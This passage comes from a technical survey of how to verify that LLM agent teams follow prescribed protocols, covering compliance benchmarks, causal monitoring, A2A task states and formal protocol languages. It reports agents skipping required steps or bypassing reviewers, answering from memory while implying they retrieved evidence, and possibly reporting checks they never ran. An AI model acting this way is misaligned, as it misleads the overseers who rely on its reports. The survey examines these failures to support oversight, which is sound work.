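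| Model | Correct answers | Whole sequence in order | Rules on call counts kept | Compliance, no enforcement | With warnings | With forced stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 98.3% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 95.0% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 93.2% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 86.4% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
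| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 94.3% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 88.9% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 87.2% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer but seldom followed the prescribed order. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the order more often than any other model, yet most of its answers were wrong. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that an agent followed the procedure, and following it is weak evidence that the answers are correct.

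The column on call counts is the most relevant to skipped steps. Models kept 86–98% of these rules, so most violations were steps in the wrong order rather than missing steps. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models often make several calls at once when they should make them one after another. That may be harmless in arithmetic, but it would do harm if one call requested an approval and the other acted on it.

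Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models, but correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Forced stops lowered compliance for three models compared with no enforcement. The paper's text describes forced stops as the worst setting for four models, but its compliance figures show three. Forced stops can also cause skipped steps, because ending a run leaves its remaining steps undone.

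The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified tasks. Half the reward was for compliance, and the rest was for a correct answer and closeness to the correct run. On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of procedure kept out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. The main comparison is with the untrained model, so measuring how much the rules contributed would require a comparison with a model rewarded only for correct answers.

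A separate experiment tested the shortcut from the opening example on 16 real Python projects. Three models answered 160 questions about where a function or class is defined, for 1,917 valid runs. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5-397B was right in 49.7% of runs and Gemma-4-31B in 48.8%, but neither model gave a correct answer in which every identifier came from a tool result. When they were told to use only retrieved evidence, the share of correct and fully supported answers rose to only 0.3% and 3.4%, respectively. Most of the other answers that counted as fully supported were refusals, which pass because they contain no identifiers to check.

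The rule is strict, since a single file name from memory makes the whole answer count as unsupported. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models never opened a file. But with ordinary instructions, correct answers fell from 52.0% for the most popular projects to 24.0% for the least popular, as one would expect if the models were partly recalling code from their training data. (Popular projects also differ in size and complexity, which could explain some of the drop.)

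### Why separate agents have no single log

AgentLTL's current rules apply to the calls of one agent and don't cover coordination between agents. In a workflow across several machines, each agent records its own events. Merging these records by timestamp may produce an order that doesn't match what any agent saw, because the machines' clocks may disagree. Events at different agents have a definite order only if a chain of messages connects them.

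This can change the verdict on a run. In an example from *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), an agent called Committer may merge a code change only if TestRunner has passed it and a security agent has cleared it. TestRunner keeps testing after its first report.

| Event | Latest test result Committer knows of |
|---|---|
| TestRunner passes the change and reports it | none |
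| Committer receives the report | pass |
| TestRunner finds a failure and reports it | pass |
| Committer merges the change | pass |
| Committer receives the second report | failure |

Committer could not have known about the failure at the time of the merge, because the report was still on its way. A log sorted by sending time lists the report before the merge, which makes it look as if Committer ignored the failure.

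Causal Past Logic evaluates a rule only on events in the deciding agent's causal past, which are its own events and any that could have influenced it through a chain of messages. Committer's rule requires that, as of the latest TestRunner event in its causal past, the tests have passed with no later failure or new round of testing. The test result must also be for the version Committer is about to merge. Publisher needs the same version check, because clearance of the first draft should not justify publishing the second.

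Each agent has a vector clock, a list of how many events of every agent lie in its past. Each message carries the sender's list and the values needed for the rules. The receiver keeps the higher number for each agent from the two lists. If TestRunner's first report was its third event and the failure its fourth, Committer's entry for TestRunner is still 3 at the merge. An old message that arrives late has lower numbers, so it can't overwrite newer information.

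Bollig built this into ZipperGen and proved that each agent's calculation gives the correct result for the events it can have information about. The central proof is machine-checked in Lean. In the code review example, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. The overhead grows with the number of agents. In a separate test, the extra data rose from 1.1 kilobytes for two agents to 17 kilobytes for 32.

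In a small trial, GPT-6 Astra wrote rules of this kind for two tasks, with three attempts at each, and all six final versions worked. In one attempt, the first version checked the wrong agent's history, but the model's own tests revealed the error.

A decision can satisfy the rule and still be harmful, as when Committer merges faulty code here. If the merge must wait for all the tests, the protocol needs TestRunner to send a message when testing is over and Committer to wait for that message. The logic also relies on what TestRunner records about itself, so the rule still holds if TestRunner sets its status to "passed" without running the tests.

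### What teams of agents leave out

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies how often groups of agents skip steps, among other failures. It sorts the failures found in runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types, a classification called MAST. The table shows the types most relevant to stalls and skipped steps, as shares of all failures, not of all runs.

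| Failure type | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| Acting differently from the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Withholding information from another agent | 0.85% |

Incorrect checks were slightly more common than missing or incomplete ones. This limits the usefulness of logs, because comparing steps can find a missing check but not an incorrect one. In one case, agents in ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, wrote a chess program that passed superficial checks such as compiling. It still had bugs when it ran, because the agents had not tested it against the rules of chess.

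These frequencies probably don't carry over to current agents from separate teams. The models were older, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. According to that paper, some failure types, including repeated steps, don't arise when each agent holds its own context. This seems too strong for repetition, because Drafter and Checker have separate contexts and can still exchange "draft" and "revise" forever.

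More recently, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) directly compared teams of Claude models with single agents. Each team or single agent wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the teams, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

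With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The lower scores mean that teams made a different compromise from the one the same model made alone. This isn't necessarily an error, since a program that misses more cases also costs less.

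Teams seem to have scored lower than single agents partly because they checked their work less. A language model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix the problem. In the detailed results for Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 percentage points higher than teams on average. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

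They call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment assigned the type of team but not the amount of testing. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. In a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance.

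Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not reliably close it either. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any module, and having the project manager write a safety specification.

A log would probably not have revealed the problem. Each of the eight subtasks covered one module, so the manager may not have assigned anyone to test the whole program. If all eight coders finish, the run contains every step of the manager's plan. A conformance check can report a missing test only if the plan includes that test, and a good way to include it is to name one agent to run it.

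### Stalls and schedules nobody tried

In the log, a stalled run looks like any other unfinished run. A rule such as "Publisher must eventually publish every cleared text" is never definitely broken while the run is open, because later events could still satisfy it. AgentLTL therefore waits until the run ends to judge such rules, but a deadlocked run doesn't end by itself.

A rule with a limit can fail earlier. AgentLTL can require one call to follow another within a certain number of calls, but in a deadlock no further calls take place, so the limit is never reached. The limit has to be in clock time, which Elkoussy and Perez say their rules don't yet cover. Even then, an alarm after an hour doesn't distinguish a deadlock from a crash or a slow model. It would help if agents also recorded what they were waiting for. In the publishing deadlock, the entries "Publisher waits for the text from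 Drafter" and "Drafter waits for 'published' from Publisher" would show that the two agents were waiting for each other.

Logs also show only the orders of events that happened. In TraceFix's task with three developers, the model checker found a deadlock in the faulty plan, but none of the nine runs with that plan stalled. Collecting more runs makes a log more likely to include an agent's rare choices, but the chance of missing one falls slowly. If Drafter bypasses Checker once in 200 runs on average, a log of 200 independent runs still has a 37% chance of containing no bypass. Even thousands of runs may not reveal a fault that depends on rare timing if they all use the same fast test server.

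### A recorded check and a proper one

Even a complete trace shows only that an agent reported a step, so a checker can't confirm from it that the agent did the step, or did it correctly. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses this problem in drug manufacturing, where staff must classify and investigate every deviation from the prescribed process. Software can verify that an agent classified a contamination and chose a permitted category, but it can't verify in the same way that the category is right.

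How much a log reveals depends on who recorded it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, distinguishes logging built into an agent's software from logging at its boundaries, for example at a tool or gateway. Built-in logging can capture more than boundary logging, including the agent's plans and reasons, but when each team runs its own agent, the teams have to trust each other's records. With boundary logging, the agent can't leave a call out of the record or invent one.

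Suppose Checker has to open each draft in a shared document store and look up its sources with a search tool before sending "cleared". The following table shows what different records would reveal.

| What Checker did | Message log | Checker's own report | Records kept by the store and search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the draft | normal | may describe a full check | no access to the draft |
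| Opened an earlier version | normal, unless the verdict names the version | may not mention it | access to the wrong version |
| Opened the draft but looked up no sources | normal | may describe a full check | access, but no searches |
| Looked up every source and misjudged the text | normal | probably looks sound | access and all the searches |

Choreography checks use the message log, which doesn't help in most of these cases. The tool records expose the first three. They are less useful if Drafter sends the text in the message itself, because the text then goes straight into the language model's prompt and Checker doesn't have to open anything. A record of the prompt would show that the model received the text, but not how carefully the model used it.

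Srinivasan and colleagues set a good standard for what counts as a test. An agent had to run the finished program on real data and see its output. Running a mock version or reading another agent's report didn't count. A protocol could define "check" just as strictly by requiring Checker to name the version and look up each source, and by accepting only the tools' own records as evidence.

A record of steps is not enough to detect the last case in the table, where Checker completed every step but reached the wrong conclusion. A person, or a different model that is less likely to make the same mistake, has to examine the text again. Checker's owner could also occasionally send it drafts with known errors and count how many it approves.

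## Agents from different companies: what the Agent2Agent protocol leaves open

Checker's owner can send it drafts with known errors, but another company that uses Checker may not know which model it runs, what its prompt contains or which tools it can call. Companies can still connect such agents through a common message standard. The most prominent is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools" (*Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*). More than 150 organisations adopted it in its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Version 1.0 still seems to be current, since it is the version that MuleSoft's November 2026 release supports, according to the company's *A2A Connector Release Notes*.

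### Cards, messages and tasks

In each A2A interaction, a client asks for work and an agent acting as the server does it. An agent can be the client in one interaction and the server in another. Each server publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of what it offers and how to reach it. The client sends the server a message containing text, files or structured data. The server can answer a simple request with another message. For longer work, it creates a task with an ID and a state, and delivers the results as "artifacts", such as a document or an image. The client gets "a card, a task ID, and the states it passes through", as the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, puts it, but it doesn't see the server's plan.

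Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the following task states, apart from one for tasks whose state is unknown.

| State | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| submitted | the server has acknowledged the task | in progress |
| working | the server is processing it | in progress |
| input-required | the server needs more input before it can go on | interrupted |
| auth-required | the server needs authentication before it can go on | interrupted |
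| completed | the task finished successfully | ended |
| failed | the task finished with an error | ended |
| canceled | the task stopped before completion | ended |
| rejected | the server decided not to do the task | ended |

A client continues an interrupted task by sending a message with the same task ID. The guide *Life of a Task* recommends the "input-required" state when, for example, a client asks for changes to an earlier result and the server can't tell which version the client means. A task that has ended can't restart, so any further request needs a new task.

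### What an agent card declares

A card must contain the agent's name, description, version, network addresses, technical capabilities, media types and skills. Each skill has an ID, a name, a description and some keywords, and may have example requests. No field specifies which messages the agent expects, in what order, or what another agent must do first. Publisher's card could list the skill "publish text", but it has no field for the rule that Checker must clear the text first. W3C's primer identified the same gap in descriptions of web services 20 years ago.

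Publisher's team could write the rule into the skill's description, where a client's language model would probably read it, but A2A software wouldn't check whether the client obeyed. A more formal option is an extension, an addition to the standard that a card can list and mark as required. The server must then refuse any client that doesn't declare support for it. A group of companies could publish its choreography as a required extension, which would ensure that all their agents claimed to use the same one, but not that they followed it.

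The order of steps therefore has to come from somewhere else. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same workflow, one built with A2A and one with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard mainly for connecting models to tools. One agent wrote a software model from a description, a second checked the model's syntax, and a third checked whether it met the description. A2A managed tasks and longer conversations without the extra code that MCP needed, but the A2A version was considerably more complex to build. In both versions, a fourth agent, the orchestrator, called the others in a fixed order. Companies that don't want a central controller would have to do without this orchestrator.

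### Two tasks that wait for each other

Suppose Buyer and Supplier are agents of two companies. Buyer asks Supplier to reserve 90 parts, and Supplier asks Buyer to approve the payment. Supplier's company doesn't allow a reservation without an approval number, and Buyer's company doesn't allow an approval without a reservation number.

| Event | Task at Supplier: reserve the parts | Task at Buyer: approve the payment |
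|---|---|---|
| Buyer requests the reservation | working | – |
| Supplier requests the approval | working | working |
| Supplier asks for the approval number | input-required | working |
| Buyer asks for the reservation number | input-required | input-required |

Each agent now needs a number that only the other can issue. Both have followed A2A correctly, and no call has failed. By default, a call returns as soon as the task ends or needs input, so there isn't even an open connection that might time out. (The A2A specification is inconsistent here, because another passage requires every call to return immediately. The deadlock occurs under either rule.)

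The standard doesn't set a deadline for the missing input. In Google Cloud's reference, a task's status consists of a state, an optional message and a time stamp. The omission is understandable, since some tasks have to wait days for a person, but each company must then decide when a wait has become a failure. A client can ask the server to cancel a task, though the server may be unable to.

This deadlock is easier to notice than the one in the publishing workflow because both tasks are marked "input-required" and each company can see both. If the circle included a third company, each company would see only two of the three tasks, so none could see the whole circle. A language model might break the deadlock, for example by issuing a provisional reservation number. That would be helpful if its company allowed it, but Drafter skipped the check in the same way, by working around an inconvenient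 rule.

### Valid messages, wrong order

A2A does restrict order within a single task. For example, a client can't send messages to a task that has ended, and a server must deliver updates in the order it generated them. A choreography also restricts order across tasks between different pairs of agents, such as by requiring Checker to review a text before Publisher publishes it. All the runs that the choreography permits can be valid A2A exchanges, but many valid A2A exchanges break the choreography. Drafter could skip Checker and send its text straight to Publisher as an ordinary request, and the task would end as "completed".

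Publisher could prevent this bypass by using A2A's authentication to accept requests only from Checker. But Checker could still send its approval before reading the draft, because access control restricts who may send a request and does not enforce the order of steps. The Linux Foundation plans an interoperability specification and expanded testing for A2A. Tests of whether messages are valid would not detect the bypass or the circular wait, because every message in both cases is valid.

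Most choreography theory assumes that each message is delivered exactly once, which A2A also doesn't guarantee. Under the A2A specification, a client that loses its connection may miss status messages, and the server decides which messages to keep in the task's history. A server's notifications to a client's web address can arrive twice, and the server may stop trying to send them after repeated failures. Clients must not rely on messages for critical information, so a verdict such as "cleared" belongs in an artifact, which the client can retrieve later.

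The verdict should also include the version of the artifact it applies to. According to *Life of a Task*, a revised artifact gets a new ID, but A2A doesn't record which earlier version it replaces, so the client has to keep track of that.

### Order that follows from information

*Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra) argues that A2A reduces all communication to delegation, which doesn't suit agents that represent independent parties. This slightly overstates the problem, since an A2A message can contain an offer and a server can reject a task. But the standard doesn't define what an offer commits anyone to, or which replies to an offer are allowed.

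*Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) presents a formal language for specifying protocols. A Langshaw protocol lists the actions each participant can take and the information each action involves. The paper's example is a purchase.

| Participant | Action | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | request a quote | ID, item |
| Seller | quote | ID, item, price |
| Buyer | accept | ID, item, price, address |
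| Buyer | reject | ID, the quote |
| Seller | instruct the shipper | ID, the acceptance, item, address, fee |
| Shipper | deliver | ID, the instruction, item, address |

"Sayso" rules determine who may set each value. Only the buyer can set the address, and only the seller can set the fee. Both can set the item and the price, but the buyer has priority for the item and the seller for the price. Once set, a value stays the same for that purchase. A participant can take an action only if each value in the action already exists or is one the participant may set. The designer therefore doesn't have to specify the order of actions. For example, the shipper can't deliver before the buyer accepts, because the address doesn't exist until then.

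Two further kinds of rule handle conflicts between actions. A "nono" rule lists two actions that must not both occur in the same purchase, such as "reject" and "deliver". A "nogo" rule means that one action blocks another, but not the reverse. For example, after a rejection, the seller can no longer instruct the shipper.

Singh and colleagues give procedures for checking two properties before anyone builds an agent. A protocol is safe if different participants can never take conflicting actions at the same time. The purchase protocol is safe only because it forbids the buyer from both accepting and rejecting. Without that rule, the buyer could accept, the seller could instruct the shipper, and the buyer could then reject just as the shipper delivered. A protocol is live if every run reaches one of the agreed endings, which in this case are rejection and delivery.

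The liveness check would find the fault in the reservation example. In a notation close to Langshaw's, the two companies' rules are:

```
Supplier: Reserve(order, approval number, reservation number)
Buyer: Approve(order, reservation number, approval number)
```

Only Supplier can set the reservation number and only Buyer can set the approval number, so neither action can come first. One repair is to let Supplier begin with a new action, Hold(order, reservation number), which sets the parts aside provisionally. Buyer can then approve, and Supplier can confirm.

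The same mechanism can make a step compulsory. If Publisher's action "publish" includes Checker's clearance, Publisher can't publish until the clearance exists. Since values never change, each draft would need its own version number as part of the ID.

Liveness in this sense guarantees only that the rules always leave the participants a possible action before the end. A buyer who never accepts or rejects can still hold everything up. Simultaneous attempts can also block each other. If the buyer tries to accept while the seller tries to quote, and each attempt sets both the item and the price, both fail because each side has priority for one of the values. Two agents that kept repeating these attempts at the same moment would presumably fail forever.

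These rules refer to a single shared record of all actions, which separate companies don't have. Singh and colleagues therefore translate the protocol into messages that participants can send without such a record, and prove that the translation is correct.

### A formal protocol in front of an existing shop

Companies are unlikely to replace their interfaces all at once. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) tests whether one side can start using a formal protocol while the other keeps its existing software. The test case is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents that can run over A2A or ordinary web requests. UCP's description consists of data formats, prose and examples.

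Writing the checkout part of UCP in Langshaw revealed that UCP works only if the agent waits for the reply to each request before sending the next. UCP's description leaves this implicit. Suppose a customer's agent changes an order from ten items to one and immediately completes the purchase. If the network delays the change, the shop processes the completion first and sells the customer ten items.

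In the simplified Langshaw version, the customer's agent submits all the details at once. The shop either reports a failure or creates the checkout, which the agent can then complete or cancel. To change an order, the agent cancels the checkout and creates a new one. The supporting software offers only the actions that are currently possible, so the programmer doesn't have to write code for the order of steps. A second program, the proxy, plays the shop's part in the protocol and translates each action into one or more web requests.

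With this arrangement, the agent completed a checkout with Google's sample shop. This is useful because a company can adopt a formal protocol without waiting for its partners. But the test covered only one simplified part of UCP, with two parties and a demonstration shop, and the customer's agent was an ordinary program. A successful purchase also doesn't show that the shop always follows the protocol, since the shop's software was written without reference to it.

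The formal version also leaves open what happens when the customer's agent sends "complete" and "cancel" at the same time. Depending on how the operator configures the server, either the first message to arrive takes effect or the shop decides which one does.

### Language models that follow a declared protocol

In Ahoy, a language model takes the programmer's place. Ahoy uses BSPL, an older protocol language in which each message lists the values its sender must already know and the values the message creates. Each value can be created only once. For example, a buyer's "accept" and "reject" both create a value called "resp", so the buyer can't send both. Software tracks which messages are possible, and the model chooses one and fills in the details.

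In the current version of these agents, the user picks the protocols and roles from a list and states a goal in ordinary language. Joshi and colleagues describe the agents as selecting their own protocols, but they leave automatic selection of roles to future work. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 in all the tests and wrote no code for any particular protocol.

| Test | What the agent did | Model calls |
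|---|---|---|
| Buy a pen | chose a $4 offer over a $5 one | 4 |
| Have orders labelled, wrapped and packed | completed the process and recognised fragile items | 11 |
| Buy goods and arrange their packing at the same time | completed both roles without mixing up their data | 20 |
| Choose a delivery method | chose express for an urgent request, and standard for a cheap or unspecified one | 3 each |
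| Receive a second order during a purchase | handled both purchases with separate budgets | 6 |

The software never had to reject a message the model proposed. This is more informative than the absence of rule violations, which the software would have prevented anyway. But there were only a few runs and no comparison with agents that lacked the protocol, a gap Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. None of the scenarios included a partner that stops answering.

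The purchase protocol contains a loophole. The buyer ends its role by sending "completed" after a purchase, but this message requires only the ID, the item and the price, which the buyer knows as soon as it has a quote. The software would therefore let an agent send "completed" without accepting the offer or receiving the goods. To prevent this, the message should also require a value that only the delivery creates. In a protocol of this kind, a designer makes a step compulsory by having a later message depend on it, and it is easy to forget one such dependency.

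### Checking a step that nobody else can see

A required step often happens entirely within one company, so no message shows whether it was done. *Verifying Compliance in Process Choreographies* (Fdhila, Knuplesch and colleagues, 2021) splits a rule that concerns several companies into assertions that each company can check on its own process.

In their main example, a manufacturer orders a part through a middleman, a supplier makes it, and a special carrier transports it. Suppose the middleman must get an official permission before the carrier performs its safety check. Both steps are private. But the middleman also sends the carrier a transport order, which both can see, so the rule can be split in two:

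- The middleman gets the permission before it sends the transport order.
- The carrier performs the safety check only after it has received the transport order.

If both assertions hold, so does the rule. To state this exactly, write *x*(*t*, *A*) if an activity of type *A* happens at time *t*. "Every *B* needs an earlier *A*" then means:

∀*b* (*x*(*b*, *B*) → ∃*a* (*x*(*a*, *A*) ∧ *a* < *b*))

If every transport order needs an earlier permission, and every safety check needs an earlier transport order, then every safety check needs an earlier permission. The companies have to agree on these assertions once, but don't have to exchange records or synchronise their clocks while the process runs. Companies that never communicate directly can use a longer chain. For example, the manufacturer and the supplier are connected through the middleman.

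An assertion can fail even when nobody has broken the rule. If the carrier does its safety check before the transport order arrives, its assertion fails, but the middleman may already have had the permission. The two companies then have to compare their records.

Sometimes the protocol has no suitable message for coordinating the order of two agents' steps. The supplier prepares the transport and then sends the carrier a waybill, but the carrier does its safety check before the waybill arrives. If the preparation must come before the safety check, the protocol needs another message from the supplier. The carrier must wait for this message to prevent a violation. Otherwise, the message can only reveal a violation after it has happened.

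In the publishing workflow, Checker's company would assert that Checker examines each text before sending "cleared", and Publisher's company would assert that Publisher puts a text online only after receiving "cleared". These assertions need version numbers too, because the formula refers only to types of activity.

This method also needs a process model of each participant, as the travel-booking check does, but each company can keep its own model private. Fdhila and colleagues implemented the method, including a model checker, and applied it to a manufacturing case. With LLM agents, each company would also have to keep its agent within the model, for example by running a generated role or withholding tools.

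Fdhila and colleagues describe an assertion as a partner's commitment, and the partner itself checks whether it has kept that commitment. The other companies have to trust the result. If that isn't enough, an outside auditor could inspect the partner's private process, or the contract could require records from tools that the partner doesn't control.

### Obligations that survive a change of plan

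All these checks assume that the agreement stays fixed during a run, but agents often have to renegotiate it. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how they can do this without losing track of what the companies still owe one another.

In one example, a buyer wants 100 units but would accept 80, and a supplier can deliver 90 for 10 each. When the agreement takes effect, the system registers three obligations: the supplier must deliver the goods, a logistics company must transport them, and the buyer must pay once it accepts them. Then a road closure threatens the delivery date, and the logistics agent proposes a later one.

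An amendment could easily change the date but overlook the payment, which isn't due yet and doesn't seem to be affected. The buyer might then believe that the old deadline still applies while the supplier relies on the old payment terms. To prevent this, the system keeps a ledger of all outstanding obligations, and an amendment must state what happens to each of them, even those that the proposal doesn't mention. Every company whose consent is necessary then confirms exactly the same text, which the system identifies by a digital fingerprint. The original agreement stays in force until all of them have done so, even if an agent has already said "accept" in conversation.

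Wang and colleagues tested this rule on cases designed to challenge it. The resulting obligations were correct in 74% of cases with the rule and 32% without it. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary business, because the test cases made forgetting an obligation especially likely. Another comparison in the study went in the opposite direction, and Wang and colleagues haven't established why. They also ran one complete collaboration among three companies' agents, from the first negotiation to the final settlement, but in only one configuration.

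If every company must confirm an amendment, one that never answers can block a change that everyone needs. The parties still know which agreement applies, although the closed road may make it impossible to fulfil. The companies also have to agree on who runs the ledger and the software that applies the rules.

### Why an agent would keep to the protocol

A company may have reasons to break a protocol that it understands. Suppose Checker's company earns a fee for each verdict, and a careful check costs it $2. If Checker sends "cleared" without reading the text, the company saves $2 and the message log looks the same. If the customer secretly tests one draft in 20 and charges a penalty for each skipped check it finds, skipping a check costs the company a twentieth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed $40 to make cheating unprofitable.

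Delays can be profitable too. If Supplier has provisionally set aside 90 parts, Buyer could leave its task waiting for input while it looks for a better price. The log would look like a deadlock, but Buyer could end the wait at any time. Supplier can protect itself with a deadline in the protocol, after which it releases the parts.

Choreographies don't usually describe agents' motives. *Pact*, by Gopinathan and colleagues, models why a self-interested agent would keep to a protocol. Designers could then look for rules that agents are both able to follow and better off following. Whether an agent is better off depends on what each party gains from each outcome, which companies may be even less willing to disclose than their processes.

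In research on agentic business process management, agents have goals and limits on the strategies they may use to reach them. For example, Checker might have the goal of returning every verdict within an hour, but be required to look up each source first. The goal and the limit conflict when the hour is nearly over. If the protocol offers only "cleared" and "revise", Checker may then guess, so the protocol should also include a message for "not checked in time".
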